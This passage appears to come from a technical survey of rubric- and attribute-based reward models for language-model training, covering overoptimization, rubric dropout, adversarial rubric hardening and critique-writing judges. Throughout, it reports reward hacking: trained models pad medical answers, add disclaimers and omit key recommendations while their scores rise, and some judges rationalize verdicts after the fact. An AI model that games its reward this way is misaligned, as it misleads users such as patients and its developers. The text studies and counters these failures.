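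| HealthBench score, medical model, at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Most of the new credit from the weak scorer was false by the end. The HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 graded, fell after step 200. The paper reports that the model lost 25% of its gain, but its printed scores work out to 19%. The training reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so a more capable language model doesn't prevent it.

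Training against the weak scorer still helped somewhat. On the panel's grading, the medical model rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36. The untrained model scored 0.75 when the researchers put the criteria in its instructions, so it could evidently already meet many of them and only needed to be told what would be checked.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the scorer credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, an answer might get full marks for mentioning limewater without saying that it turns milky. In 35%, the scorer credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The strong scorer made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, with nearly the same proportions of each type.

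The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel models scored 79 to 81, the strong scorer 80, and the weak scorer 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong scorer matched the experts as well as the panel did, some of the 15–21% that the panel rejected may have deserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three panel models must reject a criterion for it to count. This protects against one harsh judge but not against an error that all three share. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 models, not from the models in the experiment, and each setting had only one training run.

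The study also offers a way to decide when to stop training without a panel. The researchers put the criteria in the instructions of the model being trained, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model would be to write those answers without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak scorer, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

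### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute overoptimization partly to fixed rewards. Rubrics contain many generic criteria, such as being well organized, that recur across prompts. A model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary earns credit for organization across those prompts.

As a remedy, they remove a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step and compute the reward from the rest. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for those answers must use the same remaining criteria. The scorer still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra scorer calls.

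A small example shows why this might help. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 4 points under the full rubric, one on a single criterion worth 4 and the other on four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a one-in-two chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal in favour of the answer that relies on one criterion is therefore noisier. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

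They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the models' answers to prompts from outside the training data. The table shows Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
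| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science look solid, but those in medicine may be noise. Every figure comes from a single run except the one for the four-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which the researchers trained twice. The run in the table scored 26.2, which gives the largest gain in medicine and is the basis for the paper's claim of up to 3% there. The other run scored 23.1, slightly below the model trained without dropout.

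The same doubt applies to block dropout, an extension that removes similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria repeat one requirement, independent 50% dropout removes all three only one time in eight, while block dropout removes them half the time. Block dropout did better in all six of the paper's comparisons. But for the four-billion-parameter medical model, the comparison uses the later run of each method, where block dropout led by 2.8 points. In the earlier runs, it trailed by 1.1 points.

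Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The largest science model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with 50% dropout, and peak scores were about the same either way. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's score late in training. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout, which is most useful when the developer doesn't know where the peak is.

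In medicine, two variations did worse than ordinary training. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the score by half a point, presumably because too little of the rubric remained. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers, which may be the ones the model is learning to exploit, lowered it by 1.2 points.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even an accurate scorer misses qualities that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong scorer. They had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

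The judges who did not see the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows how those ratings changed with training, for RubricHub's medical prompts and for HealthBench's prompts.

| Quality | Change, RubricHub prompts | Change, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
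| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the criteria reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight goes to the presence of content such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that check for errors or forbid something, and 3.6% of the total goes to checking that the answer's claims are true. The imbalance is understandable, because someone writing criteria can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be bloated or subtly wrong.

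As expected from this imbalance, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose during training from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Disclaimers, which are easy to add, showed the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

All this evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. Nobody rebalanced the weights and trained again to see whether the reversal went away. The HealthBench results don't test this either. The decline was smaller there, but more likely because the answers grew less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8, than because 22.5% of the weight goes to faults. The researchers consider the smaller effects consistent with that better balance, but the judges whose ratings appear in the table did not have the HealthBench criteria, so the balance of those criteria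 can't have affected the ratings.

The judging without a rubric also had its own criteria. Its prompt named and defined the five qualities and told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it builds in some of the preference for the untrained model. The scale for factual correctness counted false claims, giving 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long gets a lower mark even if the same share of its claims is false. This seems to be roughly what happened, because when the model met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answer tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of them (−0.01). The lower mark may still be right, since a patient could act on any one of the false claims.

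*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with other models and three training runs per setting. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%, so the reversal in medicine doesn't depend on one panel of judges. In science, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1%. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue. Judging without a rubric therefore doesn't reliably measure quality in every subject.

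### Attacking the rubric before training

Rubric Armor, a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for omissions in rubrics before training begins. It produced the most accurate rubrics in their comparison. In one of their examples, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The method works in rounds:

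1. A language model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while containing a serious defect.
2. The scorer grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks that the defect is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other criteria still work.

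The process ends after seven rounds or after three in a row without a change. The full method's rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Removing either half of the attack eliminated most of that gain. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberately making them bad. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria.

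The researchers then trained three models with each kind of rubric. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval after its correction for length.

| Model | Before training | Rubrics straight from the prompt | Rubric Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.6 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.9 | 30.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.4 |

The advantage almost disappears for the strongest of the three. GPT-4.1 judged these contests and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave the rewards in training, so the two may favor the same kinds of responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the results as only indirect evidence against reward hacking, because the main evidence is that the gains survive correction for length and style.

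The attack is also much weaker than training. It makes at most seven attempts on one prompt, whereas the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues sampled about a million answers (16 for each of 12,500 prompts, five times over). A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn a trick such as the bulleted summary on one prompt and use it on all the others, which an attack on a single rubric is unlikely to reveal. The method is probably better at catching missing facts than padding.

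### When good things don't add up

Even with accurate scores and a complete list of attributes, raising one attribute improves an answer only if nothing more important gets worse. A weighted sum can increase even when this condition fails. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the sum itself, more than the missing criteria, causes the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Training raised its usual score, based on the criteria written for each case, from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. That score uses criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear instead of buried in text. When told only "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'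 criteria for the case.

To trace the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded the change in reward, which is scored out of 100. Naming a medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore omit the key recommendation and still increase its reward by naming medical items.

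Their remedy, protocol-level rubrics, groups a checklist into two to five stages, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a stage's weight only if it meets all of that stage's criteria. Each stage also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the stage's credit whatever else the answer contains.

Grouping criteria changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a stage has four equally weighted criteria, and the model meets three easy ones 90% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a one-percentage-point improvement on any criterion adds the same expected reward. When all four must hold, the gain from a one-point improvement is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16 for an easy one, so improving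 the hard criterion adds four and a half times as much.

The table compares different rewards for the four-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs.

| Reward in training | Score on case criteria | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped into stages word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
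| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The strongest evidence for the paper's explanation comes from the two rows that keep every criterion word for word and change only how the verdicts combine. These changes recover about a third of the lost appropriateness or slightly more, while shortening the answers recovers almost none. This agrees with the 2024 finding that a length correction did not stop overoptimization. A penalty on drift restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning, which fits Gao and colleagues' observation that such a penalty acts like early stopping.

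Even with this remedy, appropriateness remains 17 points below the untrained model's, because the stage scores are still summed and extra material across stages still raises the total. Answers grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after. In medicine, a single overall score for the whole checklist, which Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work best, did as well without any regrouping, though it does not give separate scores for each criterion. Protocol-level rubrics were clearly better only in science, where they recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

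Training the same model to imitate good example answers, without reinforcement learning, worked even better on this measure. The model then scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. The rubrics' subject matter evidently did harm only when a weighted sum turned it into a reward.

The problem also varies by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they suggest a model may work extra material into a story instead of appending it.

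### Capping each attribute

All these repairs let the model keep raising a score. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed to stop rewarding each part of a composite reward once that part was high enough. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes the method and tests a version that uses only one reward model.

The developer first trains a model to maximize the reward with no penalty on drift and plots the gold score along the way. The reward level at which the gold score stops improving is the proxy point. A second training run then keeps the model close to the original while bringing each reward to its proxy point. The usual way to do this is to optimize a sum with adjustable multipliers:

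closeness to the original model + μ1 × (r1 − θ1) + μ2 × (r2 − θ2) + …

Here r1 is the first attribute's reward, θ1 is its proxy point, and μ1 is a multiplier. Training raises the multiplier while the reward is below its proxy point and lowers it once the reward reaches that point. If r2 measures detail, training rewards added detail only until r2 reaches its proxy point, θ2.

Such caps suit attribute-based reward models because each attribute can be capped separately, while a black-box reward has only one number to cap. They would also address the runaway completeness in the medical experiments. Finding the proxy points is difficult because it takes a gold score and a training run deliberately continued into overoptimization. The right cap on detail presumably also depends on how accurate the model's answers are, so points found for one model may be wrong for another.

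Recent work on constraints often sets minimums instead. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies training that maximizes one main objective while keeping every secondary objective above a minimum. A minimum for safety keeps training from giving up too much safety for helpfulness, but it doesn't limit how far training can push the helpfulness score.

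## Attribute scores and written critiques as explanations

The medical rubrics rewarded bloated answers partly because hardly any criteria penalized bloat. A critique is a free-text assessment of an answer with no fixed list of criteria, so a language model writing one can object to bloat or any other fault it notices, even one nobody foresaw. Some reward models write critiques before they score, which gives a second way to explain why one answer beat another.

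Suppose a user asks for a noodle dinner for four and mentions that one guest is allergic to peanuts. Answer A is a detailed recipe with a peanut sauce, and answer B is a plainer one with soy and ginger. The table shows how an attribute-based reward model with three attributes might score them out of 10.

| Attribute | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Added to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
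| Detail | 0.3 | 9 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Readability | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Reward | | 8.8 | 7.7 | 1.1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.1 for the dangerous recipe, A, means that 75% of people would be expected to prefer it to B. A language model asked for a critique might write: "A is fuller and easier to follow, but its sauce contains peanut butter and one guest is allergic to peanuts. B is safe to serve."

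The attribute scores correctly show that A won because it has more detail and reads slightly better, but they don't show that it should have lost. Changing the weights can't fix the ranking, because A scores at least as high as B on every attribute. If the scorer cut A's factuality to 2 because of the peanuts, B would win by 7.7 to 5.3, but the stated reason would be wrong, which is another case of leakage.

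### Five tests

The table compares the two kinds of explanation on the same tests.

| Test | Attribute scores | Written critique |
|---|---|---|
| Can it name a reason nobody foresaw? | No | Yes, if the model notices it |
| Can a person check it? | Easily for a yes-or-no criterion, hardly for a 9 on detail | Yes, where it points to something in the answer |
| Can it be compared across answers? | Yes, if the same scorer marked them all | Only after someone splits it into separate claims |
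| Can someone edit it to change the reward? | Yes, by a predictable amount | Perhaps, but the effect is hard to predict |
| Does it describe what produced the reward? | The sum does, but the scores may not match their names | Not necessarily |

Attribute scores do better on the comparison test because every answer gets a score on every attribute. If a critique doesn't mention allergies, the model may have checked and found no problem, or it may never have checked.

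A reward built from scores is also easier to edit. A developer could add an attribute for respecting the user's stated constraints. If A scored 1 on it and B scored 10, any weight above about 0.12 would put B first. Once the scorer had marked the other answers on the new attribute, the developer could also calculate how it changes their rewards. With a critique, the effect of an edit depends on how the reward model turns the text into a reward.

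### Reward models that write before they score

A conventional reward model scores an answer in one pass. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that first writes a critique of the answer and then uses it to predict the score. On RewardBench, this raised accuracy over conventional reward models by 4.65 percentage points at eight billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. A workshop abstract of the paper also claims that written reasoning can represent several people's preferences, whereas a conventional reward model learns their average.

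Generative reward models go further and write the judgment itself as text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. For each prompt, the model writes its own principles, critiques the answers by those principles and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of +1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Because the text differs each time, developers can sample many judgments and add up each answer's scores.

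The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first classifies the prompt as a reasoning task or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and justifies the weights. It then discusses both answers, quoting or summarizing them, and picks the better one.

In one example, RM-R1 compares two answers that list the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gives accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. Unlike an attribute-based reward model with such weights, RM-R1 doesn't score the answers on each criterion and add up the results. Its training rewards only choosing the right winner, so its verdict need not follow the weights.

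The same example shows why checkable explanations are useful. RM-R1's critique marks down one answer partly for listing "vision loss", on the grounds that it is untypical of the disease. Chen and colleagues praise the model for spotting inaccuracies, but vision loss is a recognized complication, since sickled cells can block blood vessels in the eye. A reader can catch this mistake by looking up the claim, but a low accuracy score alone wouldn't have shown which claim to check.

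### Accuracy with and without the text

The table compares versions with more and less writing. The first three rows average over four sets of tests and the last two over three benchmarks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Reward model | With the text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique-out-Loud, 27B, rebuilt by DeepSeek, against a conventional reward model | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek's generative model, 27B, against the same conventional model | 69.9 | 68.6 |
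| DeepSeek's generative model, with and without writing principles | 69.9 | 67.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B, against a version trained to give only the verdict | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| The same comparison with about 9,000 training examples | 79.2 | 76.6 |

The first row is far less favourable to Critique-out-Loud than its developers' own results. On RewardBench alone, DeepSeek's rebuilt version scored 82.0, against 81.7 for the conventional model. DeepSeek used a different language model and different training data, and researchers may put less effort into a rival method than into their own, so the original gain may be real but not hold in other settings.

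The gain for RM-R1 doesn't come from the text alone either. In the fourth row, the version that writes explanations was trained by reinforcement learning, while the other learned verdicts directly. In the last row, the version that writes explanations learned from those of stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, and may have picked up some of their judgment. The rubric format seems to matter less than the reasoning as a whole. When Chen and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, telling it to begin by writing rubrics or solutions raised its RewardBench score from 89.5 to 90.1.

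Writing seems to help reward models most when they use the text to work out the right answer. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored 91.8 on mathematics, compared with 59.2 for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward. On chat, the scores were 74.2 and 71.8. The models differ in more than their writing, but rubrics seem unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points on mathematics and only two on chat. DeepSeek's model, which writes principles and critiques, did worse than its conventional rival on questions with verifiable answers (59.8 against 66.7).

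Sampling more text also helps. Adding up the scores from 32 judgments raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model to 71.0, and having a second reward model choose which of the 32 to use raised it to 72.8. The second model gives no written reasons for its choice, so the final reward is only partly explained.

### Whether the critique produces the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the result. A weighted sum is faithful about its last step by construction, but a critique may not be faithful, because a language model can lean towards a verdict first and then write reasons that fit it. To test this directly, a researcher could delete the sentence about peanuts, have the reward model score the recipe again and see whether the score rises. Several experiments come close to that test.

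Liu and colleagues tried to improve the rebuilt Critique-out-Loud model by sampling eight critiques instead of one. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for their own model. They explain that the predicted number hardly varied "even though the critique has changed a lot". That suggests the number depended mostly on the answer. But the critiques may have made the same points in different words, in which case the number should have stayed the same.

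In another of their experiments, GPT-4o wrote principles for each case, and the researchers kept those that had led it to the right marks. With these principles, GPT-4o's accuracy on hard chat cases rose only from 76.1% to 77.8%, so its marks can't have depended much on them. The smaller Gemma 2 27B improved from 59.1% to 68.0%, so written guidance may matter more to weaker judges. Both gains are probably inflated, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the principles.

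There is also evidence that a critique's content can matter, since its effect on a reward model can depend on its author. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) added critiques to reward model training and found that the effect on accuracy grew with the size of the model that wrote them. In an early trial, a small number of human critiques did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

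Training can teach models to write reasons after the fact. For some training examples, Liu and colleagues told the model which answer was best before it wrote its critique, and found that these critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 to imitate justifications that stronger models had written for choices people had already made, although RM-R1 itself writes its reasoning before its verdict.

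Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed irrelevant information rather than the critique. They had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, so that neither was really better. They showed these pairs to five judge models with seven to nine billion parameters, with labels saying which summary came from a language model and which from older software. They first swapped the labels and then revealed the correct ones. The judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same.

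Their explanations apparently changed even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is implausibly large under their formula, because the numerical representations of two explanations of the same pair would have to point in largely opposite directions. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In a separate test that padded one summary, the changes were between 0.08 and 0.28.

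The plain judge's output format put the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the verdict. In the remedy that worked best, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with a quotation for each, and can't revise them afterwards. Using only these notes, it then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and the equally weighted scores decide the winner. With this remedy, judges changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases.

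Some of that stability comes from declaring ties, which the method did on 82% to 94% of unlabelled pairs. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, but it doesn't show how well the method handles pairs with a real difference. Merely naming the four criteria in the prompt didn't protect judges from padding. When the researchers padded one summary, 9% to 14% of these judges' verdicts shifted toward it, compared with 4% to 11% for the plain judge and at most 2% with fixed notes. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

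### Rewarding the right reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They used HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset in which experts explain their choices, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them one to one with the expert's. Rationale consistency is the share of the expert's points that the judge also gave.

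In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert's main complaints about the losing answer were that it left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the character limit. OpenAI's o3 found three of the expert's four points, while the smaller o3-mini found none. It praised the winner's emojis and the heading that labeled its ads as under 100 characters, but did not count the characters. Both models picked the right answer, so a test that scored only their verdicts would have rated them equally.

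Wang, Liu and colleagues found that training a reward model only on whether its verdict was right made its reasons worse. They trained another model on the product of a score for whether its verdict was right and a score for its reasons.

| | Untrained | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
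| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench, 30B model | n/a | 75.7% | 82.0% |

When trained on verdicts alone, the reward model increasingly seemed to pick a winner and then praise it. Training it on reasons as well improved its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. An assistant trained with this reward model scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only model. On creative writing, however, the reward model's own reasons were hardly closer to people's than before training.

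A judge whose reasons match an expert's may not have used those reasons to reach its verdict. It could choose by length and learn to write whatever experts usually write. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model produced verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict trains the model to get both right, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons lead to the verdict. The strongest of the 19 models they tested scored only about 0.4 on matching experts' reasons, though two experts explaining the same choice wouldn't match perfectly either.

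Other recent methods also compare critiques with human ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measures precision, the share of the model's points that match a person's, and recall, the share of the person's points that the model found. Precision penalizes a model that lists every possible fault to match a few. *R-Align* (2026) checks only whether the critique captured the factors that decided the expert's verdict. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits critiques into single claims and keeps vague praise and mistakes, because removing them could make a poor critique look better.

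These methods need people to write reasons. *Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids this by comparing justifications that reach the same verdict and training the judge to prefer the better-supported one. Faults in a justification include false evidence, overlooked issues that should affect the decision, and a verdict that conflicts with the judge's own assessments. For example, a critique that picked the safe recipe for its readability would lose to one that picked the same recipe and mentioned the peanuts.

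### Whether critiques help readers find faults

The main early evidence comes from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported that people preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so having a reader who can check the critiques helps, at least for code.

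A critique can also make a judge less likely to check an answer itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied language models that judge an answer after reading arguments from the model that proposed it and from a critic. One judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss, worked through the problem itself when it had only one side's argument. When it had opening statements from both sides, it relied on them instead, even when its verdict was correct. Another judge, Qwen3.5, did its own checking in nearly every case where its verdict was correct.

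Critics failed in a similar way. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem instead of going back to the original question. In the recipe example, such a critic might check whether the sauce was a good peanut sauce. These were all language models, and people may defer to a critique more or less than models do.

### What people prefer in an explanation

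A developer might train a model on people's choices of the better of two explanations. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied what such choices depend on by scoring explanations on attributes. The explanations were step-by-step answers to mathematical and logical questions, 1,367 from Chatbot Arena and 80 from MT-Bench, and people had chosen between pairs of these answers.

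GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model OLMo 32B scored the rationales on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a sample. For each scorer, the researchers trained a set of decision trees to predict people's choices from the scores. Unlike a weighted sum, decision trees can capture interactions between attributes. The researchers then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs, to rank the attributes by their influence on the predictions.

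Four scorers and two datasets give eight rankings. Correctness is among the top five attributes in all eight and completeness in seven. Plausibility, defined as sounding right whether or not it is true, is in the top five for every scorer on Chatbot Arena but only for GPT-4o on MT-Bench. Faithfulness, defined as being supported by the model's actual computation or by the evidence provided, is in the top five only once. People can't see a model's computation, so they can hardly favor a faithful account of it in their choices. Training critiques on such choices would probably make them more convincing but not more faithful.

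The rankings also depend on the scorer, as the weights of compositional preference models did. On MT-Bench, more informative rationales did better according to Gemini's and the researchers' scores but worse according to GPT-4o's and OLMo's. Three of the paper's authors produced the human scores, and they didn't measure how well they agreed. The study covers explanations of a solution, so its results may not carry over to critiques of someone else's answer.

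### When to use which, and what hybrids keep

Attribute scores are better when the same measurement must be repeated, such as when tracking how answers change during training or changing a policy on safety across all prompts. Critiques work better for reviewing a single answer, especially an unusual one, and for finding attributes missing from the list. If critiques of many answers mention ignored allergies or dietary rules, a developer can add an attribute for respecting stated constraints and score later answers on it.

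The fixed-notes method combines quotations a person can check with a sum a person can redo, but its list of criteria is closed. RM-R1 writes new criteria for each prompt but has no such sum. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring a quotation for each attribute score and adding an open field, with a fixed penalty, for any serious fault outside the list. In the recipe example, the judge would use that field to quote the peanut butter and the guest's allergy, and a penalty above 1.1 would put B first.

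The open field would make the reward less predictable. A judge that made up an allergy could ruin a good recipe's score, just as a wrong safety verdict does under a hard constraint. The quotation limits that risk because a simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the prompt or the answer, though not whether they amount to a fault.
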